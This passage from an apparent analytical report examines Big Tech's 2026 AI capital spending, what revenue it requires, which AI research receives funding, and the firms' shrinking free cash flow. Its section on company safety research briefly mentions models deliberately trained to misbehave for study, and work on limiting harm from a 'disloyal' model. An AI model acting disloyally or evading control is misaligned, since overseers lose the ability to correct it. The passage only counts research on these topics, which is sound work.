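| Company | July to September 2026 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
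| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total depends slightly on definitions. Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion for Amazon, which would lower the quarter's total to about $207 billion.

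Not all of this money goes on AI. Amazon's budget also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for about $51 billion, or roughly two-thirds, of the quarter's spending. Alphabet put the vast majority of its spending into technical infrastructure, with about 65% of that going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres.

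Higher prices also explain some of the growth. In April, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to more expensive components, because demand for AI chips had left memory in short supply (李 (2026), in *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估*). It has since lowered its 2026 figure to $170 billion. Amy Hood, the finance chief, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

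### R&D and stakes in AI labs

Alphabet reported R&D expense of about $61 billion for 2025 and Meta about $57 billion. Microsoft reported about $32 billion for the year to June 2025. Amazon reported nearly $110 billion for 2025 in a broader category, "technology and infrastructure", which includes the cost of running much of its existing equipment. These amounts include depreciation, so they overlap with capital expenditure, and most of the work they fund is on products.

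The companies also own parts of the leading independent labs. In October 2025, Microsoft told investors that its investment in OpenAI had grown roughly tenfold, which would make it worth around $130 billion. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and part of SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI lab.

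The value of these stakes is a poor measure of how much research they pay for. Alphabet gained $99 billion on its holdings in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $8.7 billion on them in the third, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). The gain was almost twice Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter, but it mostly reflected a rise in what other investors would pay for the shares and gave the labs no money.

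Microsoft's accounts are a little more informative, because they include its share of OpenAI's losses, which reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion between July and September 2025. But OpenAI loses money on running ChatGPT as well as on research, and the accounts don't separate the two.

### The Chinese companies

China's largest technology companies spend far less. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which is less than Amazon spent between July and September 2026. Tencent's capital expenditure was about 77 billion yuan ($11 billion) in 2024. In late 2025 it said a chip shortage was holding its spending below plan. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is private, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026.

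Together these come to roughly $50 billion a year, or 7% of what the four American companies are spending. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and the companies may have raised their budgets since. American export controls also limit which chips they can buy, so they may want to invest more than they do.

DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, began with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded both, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that DeepSeek would work on AGI and that venture capitalists were a poor fit because they needed to cash out. DeepSeek said the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

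Those experiments can cost much more than the final run, as OpenAI's spending shows.

### How much of it is research?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on answering users' requests and $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models it released cost well under $1 billion. Most of the remaining research and development money paid for experiments and for training that never led directly to a product.

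Even a very large final training run costs little compared with the hyperscalers' budgets. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3's training, would need about 69 million chip-hours if each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million. That is about one five-thousandth of what the hyperscalers will spend this year, so they are clearly not building all these data centres for a few enormous training runs.

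The hyperscalers don't publish a breakdown of how they use their compute. Hood said that about half of Microsoft's spending in the third quarter of 2025 went on short-lived assets such as chips. According to CIO Dive, she said the spending was for Azure customers, AI products, research and development, and replacing old equipment, but she didn't say how much went to each.

A rough estimate therefore needs three assumptions. The first is that three-quarters of the $730 billion, or about $548 billion, pays for AI computing. The other two are about how much of that capacity AI labs use, including the hyperscalers' own labs, and how much of the labs' share goes to research and training instead of serving users.

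| | Labs' share of AI capacity | Research and training share of labs' use | Capacity for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 30% | $49 billion |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | $137 billion |
| High | 70% | 70% | $268 billion |

The results range from 7% to 37% of the total. The research share would be about 70% based on OpenAI's 2024 split, but it is probably lower now because AI products have many more users. The estimate of the labs' share is little more than a guess.

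These figures also exceed the yearly cost of the research. If the equipment lasts six years, the $137 billion of capacity in the middle case costs about $23 billion a year in depreciation, not counting electricity and researchers' pay. Much of this cost appears again in the labs' own budgets as rent.

Research that might take decades to produce results gets much less. Most experiments at a frontier lab test changes that could go into its next model. No company publishes the share of compute that supports longer-term ideas, but if it were a tenth of the compute in the middle case, that would be $14 billion of capacity, or 2% of the year's capital expenditure.

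### Spending as a forecast

Sarma and colleagues describe the hyperscalers' investments as an implicit forecast, which they call the "market weight signal". Unlike people who predict AGI in interviews, these companies lose money if they are wrong. The review compares their spending with the AI boom of the 1980s. The four hyperscalers now spend roughly $500 million about every six hours, which is what the most ambitious single project of that boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received over a decade.

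Comparing Cyc with the $730 billion makes the present boom look more like a bet on AGI than it is. Cyc was a research project, whereas much of the $730 billion pays for data centres that customers are already waiting to rent. It would be better to compare Cyc with only the research part of today's spending, which is still vastly larger but much harder to measure.

Large spending is strong evidence that a company expects AGI only if companies that don't expect it would probably have spent less. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a company's executives expect AGI within ten years, and that executives who expect it would spend this much 90% of the time. If other executives would spend this much only 10% of the time, seeing the spending should raise our estimate to 90%. If they would do so 60% of the time, our estimate should rise only to 60%.

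Sarma and colleagues give several reasons to think the second case is closer to the truth. Companies may spend because a rival might get to AGI first, even if they think the chance is small. The hyperscalers also have few other investments large and attractive enough to absorb so much cash, so some of the spending may only reflect how much cash they have.

Predictions and spending can also reinforce each other, so they aren't independent evidence. The companies that invest the most often make the boldest claims about AI. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. A prediction like that helps a lab raise money, and observers can then cite the money as a sign that the prediction is credible. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype makes opportunities seem fleeting, which pushes investors to commit before they can check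 the promise. His argument is about venture capital and applies less directly to companies that can fund AI from their own profits.

One company's belief in AGI can lead to another company's capital expenditure, as with OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, nearly 20 times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Microsoft needs to believe that OpenAI will pay in order to fulfil the contract, but it can do so without believing that OpenAI will build AGI.

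The day after the companies announced the contract, Satya Nadella played down the prospect of AGI arriving soon, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure sees 40% revenue growth in Q1*. Microsoft had just reported almost $35 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter. He may have been cautious because he was talking to investors, but he also expressed doubts in private emails in 2018.

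The new agreement suggests that Microsoft had stopped treating AGI as a remote possibility. It extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. It also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft had earlier accepted a contract that would have ended its rights at AGI. Its wish to keep them shows that it gave AGI some chance of arriving by 2032, though a cautious company might have asked for the same terms even if it put the odds at one in twenty.

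Amazon justifies the largest budget of the four without relying on AGI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, points to $578 billion of cloud orders that AWS has yet to fulfil. 鲍 reports that Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to be available within two or three years, and most businesses to use several of them. Someone who expected one lab to reach AGI first and take most of the profit would probably not make that forecast. The market Jassy predicts would suit Amazon, which can earn rent from all the labs.

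Fitzgerald counted how often companies mentioned "superintelligence" when discussing their third-quarter results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Google. Meta (2026), by contrast, quotes Zuckerberg in its results on progress "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". But word counts are weak evidence of whether a company expects AGI, especially since Meta uses the term for an assistant that people can already try.

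How much a company spends is a poor guide to how strongly it believes in AGI. Amazon spends more than anyone else but hardly mentions AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba have far smaller budgets, but DeepSeek set out to build AGI with a hedge fund's money, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal. Differences in wealth and access to chips explain much of the gap in spending.

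A company that didn't expect AGI might still spend this much, depending mostly on whether it could make its money back from ordinary AI products.

### What the spending has to earn

Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and everything they buy lasts six years. They have to recover $122 billion a year to cover the original cost. They also need a return on the money that remains tied up. It falls from $730 billion to zero over the six years, so it averages $365 billion, and a 10% return on that is $36.5 billion a year:

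$730 billion ÷ 6 + 10% × $365 billion ≈ $158 billion a year

That $158 billion has to come from the revenue left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, but before subtracting depreciation. If half of revenue is left at that stage, the companies need $316 billion of additional revenue a year.

Chips may not stay useful for six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. With a four-year life, the companies would have to recover $182.5 billion a year instead of $122 billion, and would need $438 billion of revenue. But buildings last much longer than servers. Alphabet expects its data centres to last between 7 and 40 years. The last row below applies Alphabet's 65–35 split to all four companies and assumes that the buildings last 20 years.

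| Assumed life | Needed per year, before depreciation | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Six years for everything | $158 billion | $316 billion |
| Four years for everything | $219 billion | $438 billion |
| Six years for servers, 20 for buildings | $137 billion | $275 billion |

A 50% margin is realistic for a cloud business. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on $46.0 billion of sales in the third quarter, a margin of 39% after depreciation. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Google Cloud made $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion, or 36%. Both margins would be higher before depreciation. But AI services could be less profitable than older cloud services. Microsoft's cloud gross margin fell in 2025, which the company attributed to building AI infrastructure and to customers using AI features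 more.

The hyperscalers don't report AI revenue consistently, so cloud revenue is the best available comparison. The table shows each company's latest quarterly cloud revenue multiplied by four. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's quarterly revenue, so its figure is an estimate based on Azure's revenue of more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025 and its growth since.

| Cloud business | Revenue per year at the latest rate | Growth over a year | Revenue added in that year |
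|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $184 billion | 39% | $52 billion |
| Google Cloud | $123 billion | 103% | $62 billion |
| Azure | about $130 billion | 48% | about $42 billion |
| Total | about $437 billion | about 55% | about $156 billion |

At this pace, the three businesses would add $316 billion of revenue in about two years. Some of the new revenue is unrelated to AI, and some has to pay for equipment bought in 2024 and 2025. But AI also brings in revenue outside the cloud, mainly from advertising and from subscriptions to chatbots and other software.

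Meta has to rely on advertising instead. If it spends $140 billion this year and its equipment lasts six years, it needs about $61 billion of extra revenue a year, at a 50% margin, to earn that back. Its quarterly revenue rose from $51.2 billion to $64.6 billion over the past year, or about $53 billion on an annual basis, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). AI can't account for all of that growth, since Meta's advertising also grew before it spent so much on computers. Still, Meta could earn back this year's budget by improving its existing business, even without superintelligence.

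The 2026 spending can pay off without AGI, as long as sales of AI and advertising keep growing quickly for a few more years. Executives with no view about AGI could look at these numbers and reasonably decide to build, so the spending is weak evidence of what executives believe about AGI.

The companies would need much more revenue if they spent this much every year. By the sixth year they would be using six years' worth of equipment at once, and would need to earn $949 billion a year before depreciation, which would take about $1.9 trillion of revenue. That is more than the roughly $1.6 trillion a year that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together now take in from everything they sell.

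The four companies already plan to increase their budgets. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks their combined budgets will probably reach $1 trillion unless the industry agrees to slow down. Spending that much would require $433 billion of revenue a year on top of the $316 billion for 2026, or about $750 billion in total.

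Jassy predicts that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If all three cloud businesses grew by 40% a year for two years, they would add about $420 billion. Advertising and other products would have to supply the remaining $330 billion, which would be difficult but not absurd for companies of this size. Jassy also thinks AWS could reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. That would take average growth of 40% a year over five years, or 18% a year over ten, which is less than half its current rate.

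Even $1.9 trillion a year wouldn't require AGI as most of the companies define it. If workers earn about half of the world's roughly $115 trillion annual output, $1.9 trillion is a little over 3% of their pay. AI that wrote software, answered customers and handled paperwork could be worth that much even if it couldn't do most intellectual work. But it would have to be far more useful than the AI businesses buy today, and the companies would have to keep decent margins despite competition. An executive who approves several more years of rising budgets is therefore betting more heavily on AI progress than one who approved only the 2026 budget.

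Some of the revenue already depends on people who expect AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest customers for computing power, and OpenAI's current sales can't cover all it has ordered. If investors fund OpenAI because they expect AGI, Microsoft earns ordinary cloud revenue as a result, and could lose much of it if the investors changed their minds.

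## Which AI research gets the money, and which does not?

A frontier lab runs most of its experiments to develop its next model, which is nearly always a large language model. Some well-known researchers think that language models won't lead to AGI and that they draw money away from other approaches. No company publishes its research budget by topic, so most studies of which research gets funded count papers instead, recording who wrote each one, what it was about and who cited it.

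### Companies and universities

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's group made a breakthrough in image recognition using graphics chips designed for video games. Few researchers had expected these chips to matter so much for AI. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated the surprise as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects the chips hardly affected, such as software engineering. They used the other conferences to estimate what each kind of organisation would have published on AI if neural networks had not taken off.

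| Organisation | Papers a year at each AI conference, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The companies' gain was large compared with their average of only 23 papers a year at each computer science conference. They also wrote more about neural networks than universities did, which suggests that access to computing power explains part of the gap. Pay probably explains some of the rest. Large companies hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count that Ahmed and Wahed cite.

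The table compares the lower-ranked universities' publications with an estimate, not with their earlier output, so they may not have published less than before. The estimate is right only if AI conferences would otherwise have developed much like the other conferences.

Companies' lead in people and computing kept growing. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities'. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author grew much less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

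Companies now build nearly all notable AI models, while universities write most AI papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities produced one. The list favours models that set records, which usually take a lot of computing. Universities wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024, and companies wrote less than 12%. Companies working alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and only six of those from 2024.

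Companies keep more of their research secret than they used to, but they have probably not become worse at it. Stanford HAI found that 80 of 95 models were released without the code used to train them.

### Do companies narrow the field?

A field can settle on one approach too soon. Early military demand led the nuclear industry to adopt a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use, and the industry then found it hard to change. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked for signs of something similar in AI.

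Klinger and colleagues started with 1.84 million papers from a large preprint server, where researchers post work before formal publication, and picked out those on AI. They used software to sort the papers into about 560 topics based on which words tended to appear together. A field is more diverse if 1,000 papers cover 100 topics evenly than if 900 of them cover the same five. The team used three measures of this kind of diversity, two of which also considered how different the topics were from one another.

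On two of the measures, diversity rose quickly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, although the number of papers kept growing fast. The third measure levelled off earlier. These results are stronger evidence that the field stopped broadening than that it narrowed.

Papers with a company author were less diverse than other papers on all three measures. They were more often about advertising, recommendations and computer chips, and less often about health, law, ethics or methods other than neural networks. The results for individual organisations were less clear. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies and may have followed their interests, or the universities and companies may both have chosen the topics that looked most promising.

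Company papers received an average of 26 citations each, compared with 14 for other papers. After Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and publication year, company papers still received about twice as many.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded the work. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. The method probably misses much of the companies' in-house research, because employees have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder.

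Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as insular and too focused on recent work, but both effects are small. Company-funded papers cited one another only about two percentage points more than average, and this tendency was even stronger among papers with other funding and among those with none. The work that company-funded papers cited was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for unfunded papers.

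Other studies are more favourable to companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis in which industry teams were more likely to write disruptive papers, which turn a field in a new direction. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier work, which found that joint papers by companies and universities were more likely to produce new and important knowledge. These findings don't contradict Klinger's, because companies could be making good use of the dominant approach while leaving others unexplored.

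Citations are a poor measure of how company money changed research. They measure attention, and a paper that introduces a popular tool, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, is cited by researchers who use it. Companies also hire researchers who are already well known, whose papers might have been widely cited anyway. Showing that companies change what people study would require tracking researchers before and after they moved to industry or started working with it, which Klinger and colleagues did not do. Counting papers also misses the experiments that nobody could afford to run.

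### The complaint about language models

In June 2024 François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence and was then at Google, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that OpenAI's success had led the top labs to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Chollet thinks that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills from little experience, and that language models mostly reapply patterns they have memorised.

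Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn by imitating what a person would say next. This gives them no feedback from the world, such as the win or loss a chess program learns from when it plays. He also objects that they stop learning when training ends, whereas people and animals keep learning all their lives.

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second:

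16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A child takes in about as much visual data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that AI should learn mainly from video and other sensory data. However, much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, so the two may not contain equal amounts of useful information.

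LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict what will happen next and what an action would change. His versions aren't meant to predict every detail. A program tracking a car on a tree-lined road should predict where the car will go, but predicting how each leaf will move would waste computation.

The labs have already adopted some of what the critics recommend. They use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming problems, strengthening the reasoning that leads to correct answers. This gives a model the kind of goal Sutton wants, at least where a computer can check the answer. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained partly in this way, and Chollet himself called it a breakthrough. Many language models now also learn from images and video.

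Language models have become far more capable since all three men first criticised them, so investors had good reasons to keep funding them. Another approach might still reach AGI sooner or more cheaply, but its supporters can't argue that language models have stalled.

### New companies for other approaches

If language models had taken all the money, researchers with other ideas would be unable to raise any. Several have raised a great deal.

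| Company | Led by | Approach | Money raised | Backers include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies | John Carmack, with Sutton since 2023 | Reinforcement learning | $20 million in 2022 | Sequoia, Patrick Collison |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Mostly secret | $3 billion in 2024 and 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, NVIDIA |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | Models of three-dimensional space | About $1.2 billion from 2024 to 2026 | Autodesk, AMD, NVIDIA |
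| AMI Labs | LeCun and Alexandre LeBrun | World models | $1.03 billion in March 2026 | Cathay Innovation, Bezos Expeditions, NVIDIA |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion in April 2026 | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Google, NVIDIA |

In 2025, Chollet also co-founded Ndea, a company that combines neural networks with a search for short computer programs that solve a problem. Ndea has not said how much it raised.

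LeCun set up AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, after leaving Meta at the end of 2025. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before their investment, although it had no product. LeBrun, its chief executive, warned that it would begin with fundamental research and, unlike an ordinary AI start-up, could not release a product within three months.

Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. Silver left DeepMind to build a system that would discover knowledge in a similar way across many subjects. The hard part will be finding a substitute for the rules of Go, which let the program check immediately and easily whether it had won.

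Each man raised slightly more in his company's first big round than Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Together they raised over 80 times the budget that Ben Goertzel could not get funded in 2010. Investors therefore seem willing to fund more than language models.

The critics have a better case about proportions. The four hyperscalers are spending about $2 billion a day in 2026, roughly what AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have raised in total. If AMI Labs spent half its money on computing, that would be about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 alone. AMI Labs may not need more at first, because a new method has to work on a small scale before it makes sense to scale it up. The shortage would matter more if its methods worked and it then had to compete at full scale.

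The researchers behind these companies are also unusually well known. LeCun and Sutton have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Silver and Sutskever helped produce some of the field's best-known results. Investors who can't judge an idea can rely on the researcher's reputation instead. A less famous researcher with an equally good idea might raise nothing, and a list of successful companies can't show how often that happens. Government funding does not fill this gap. In 2021, American agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, the same amount Alphabet spent on DeepMind in 2019.

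Language models may have helped companies pursuing alternatives to raise money. Before ChatGPT, few investors would have put $1 billion into an AI company without a product. Several of these companies' backers also profit from language models. A small stake in Ineffable Intelligence gives Google a cheap way to share in the gains if Silver is right, and NVIDIA can expect to sell chips to whichever approach succeeds.

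### Long-term research inside the labs

Sutton, LeCun and Silver have all worked for large technology companies, so those companies funded other approaches for years. The companies have protected such work in different ways, with varying success.

AlphaFold is DeepMind's best example of research that didn't need to earn money while it was under way. The lab began working on protein structures in 2016 and largely solved the problem in 2020. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the result. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes the prize as disorienting for universities because a company had conceived, carried out and paid for the research. DeepMind could do this work because it had Google's money and was free to choose a scientific problem that Google didn't need to solve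 for its products.

That freedom shrank as competition grew. In January 2023 DeepMind closed its office in Edmonton, Canada, where Sutton had led research, and a few months later it merged with Google Brain to work on Gemini. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months and made it harder to publish results that might help competitors. Google DeepMind replied that its policies still let researchers publish and contribute to the wider field.

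Hassabis said in late 2025 that Google DeepMind put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that AGI would probably need both. Outsiders can't check that split, and "innovation" could include improvements to Gemini. But the lab has also developed Genie, a series of world models that generate scenes a user can move through. A rich company that builds language models is therefore also funding LeCun's general approach, even if Google's methods differ from his.

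Meta gave LeCun's group, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), much more independence at first. The group published freely, and for years its researchers didn't have to build products. After ChatGPT, Meta set up a separate group for language-model products and moved computing power and staff to it. Most of the 14 researchers who wrote the original LLaMA paper had left Meta by 2025.

In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence division. The investment was almost 14 times what LeCun later raised. Wang told staff that FAIR would be an "innovation engine" for the division and that its best ideas would go into Meta's large models. In October the division cut about 600 jobs, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building those models. Wang said the division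 made the cuts because smaller groups would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

LeCun told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that FAIR had been very successful at research, but that Meta had been less successful at turning the results into products. He called dropping FAIR's robotics group a strategic mistake, but said people at Meta made their choices rationally. Nelson argued in 1959 that a company has little reason to keep paying for research it can't use.

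OpenAI faces the same pressure from the success of ChatGPT. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was favouring ChatGPT over longer-term research and that several senior people had left as a result. One of them, Jerry Tworek, who had helped develop its reasoning models, said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the report. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Chen and the former employees could both be right. OpenAI did spend most of its computing power on research and development in 2024, but foundational research can still be limited to language models, so Chen's claim does not show how much support went to research on replacing them.

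### What companies study about safety

Company money also affects which AI dangers researchers study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Understanding what happens inside a model | 19 |
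| Reliability on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Five other topics, including honesty and power-seeking | 11 in total |
| Dangers from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Limiting the harm a disloyal model could do | 0 |

The most popular topic, training from human feedback, is also the most useful commercially. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would pay for it even if it cared only about sales. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies also study safety to protect their reputations and comply with regulations. None of these motives gives a company much reason to study how its system interacts with a rival's.

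Delaney and colleagues identified three topics that companies would probably continue to neglect: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. The forecast for model organisms soon looked too pessimistic, because Anthropic has since published several such studies, perhaps because its founders and staff care about the subject. Delaney and colleagues had deliberately left such values out of their analysis.

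Companies do much more research on models before release than on their effects afterwards. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. But only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a set of risks that arise mostly when people use the systems. The universities published more papers overall, so the table gives the number per 1,000 papers.

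| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Errors and made-up facts | 16 | 8 |

Companies published twice as often as universities on errors, which customers notice and complain about. They published only a third as often on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customers. Neither group published much on persuasion, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper in their sample on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The counts behind the table are small and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which can miss relevant papers. Companies may also study these risks without publishing the results.

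Strauss and colleagues think that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity discourages companies from publishing research on harm their products have already caused. University researchers have less to lose, but they can't see records of what people ask chatbots and how the chatbots reply, so they can do only some of this research, however much money they receive.

A company can also object to research by its own staff. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru says Google then fired her. Google said she had resigned and that the paper had ignored relevant research. Klinger and colleagues see the episode as evidence that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of the technology they depend on.

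In July 2023 OpenAI started its main long-term safety project, giving a new team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune later reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

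## Can the spending last?

From January to September 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and the software company Oracle spent $557 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres for AI. Their operations brought in $543 billion in cash over the same months. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that capital spending had never before exceeded operating cash in figures going back to 2011.

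A shortfall of $14 billion is small for these companies, which are still very profitable. But they had a surplus of $143.5 billion in the same months of 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet have already said they will spend much more in 2027.

### How the companies pay

Operating cash still covers most of the cost. As that cash ran short, the companies bought back fewer shares. The five spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in those nine months, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier, while their dividends rose slightly to $37 billion. Alphabet bought back no shares. Companies can easily cut buybacks without breaking contracts or laying anyone off, but once they have stopped buybacks entirely, they can't save any more this way.

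The table shows the free cash flow of the four hyperscalers.

| Company | July to September 2026 | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | –$33.5 billion | –$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet | –$9.1 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Meta | –$2.1 billion | about $25 billion |
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion | about $60 billion |
| Total | –$26.1 billion | $62.4 billion |

The quarterly figures come from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), and the yearly total from Fitzgerald. The yearly figures for Meta and Microsoft are estimates based on that total and on Meta's reported cash flows. Amazon's decline has been the steepest. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025 (Amazon, 2026).

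Prior (2026), in *Oracle Leads Big Tech's AI Spending Surge*, puts the combined free cash flow of five companies, including Oracle, at $33 billion, down from $213 billion three years ago. The lower figure is consistent with the table. Oracle spent almost $24 billion more than its operations brought in during the year to May, and had a further deficit of $5.4 billion in the next quarter. Subtracting both from $62.4 billion leaves about $33 billion. But the three-year comparison makes the decline look too gradual. Fitzgerald's total for the four hyperscalers was still $209 billion a year ago, so nearly all of the fall has happened since then.

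Some of Alphabet's deficit was temporary. In the third quarter it paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and added $3.2 billion to its inventory, which includes AI chips it sells to other companies. Without those two items, its free cash flow would have been about –$0.6 billion. However, Alphabet's spending plan for the year implies capital expenditure of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51.4 billion in the third, so the next deficit may be larger even without a fine.

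Alphabet has raised far more money than it needed to cover the gap. It sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

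Microsoft still has cash left over, but on 29 October it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its last financial year. Xinhua reported that Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

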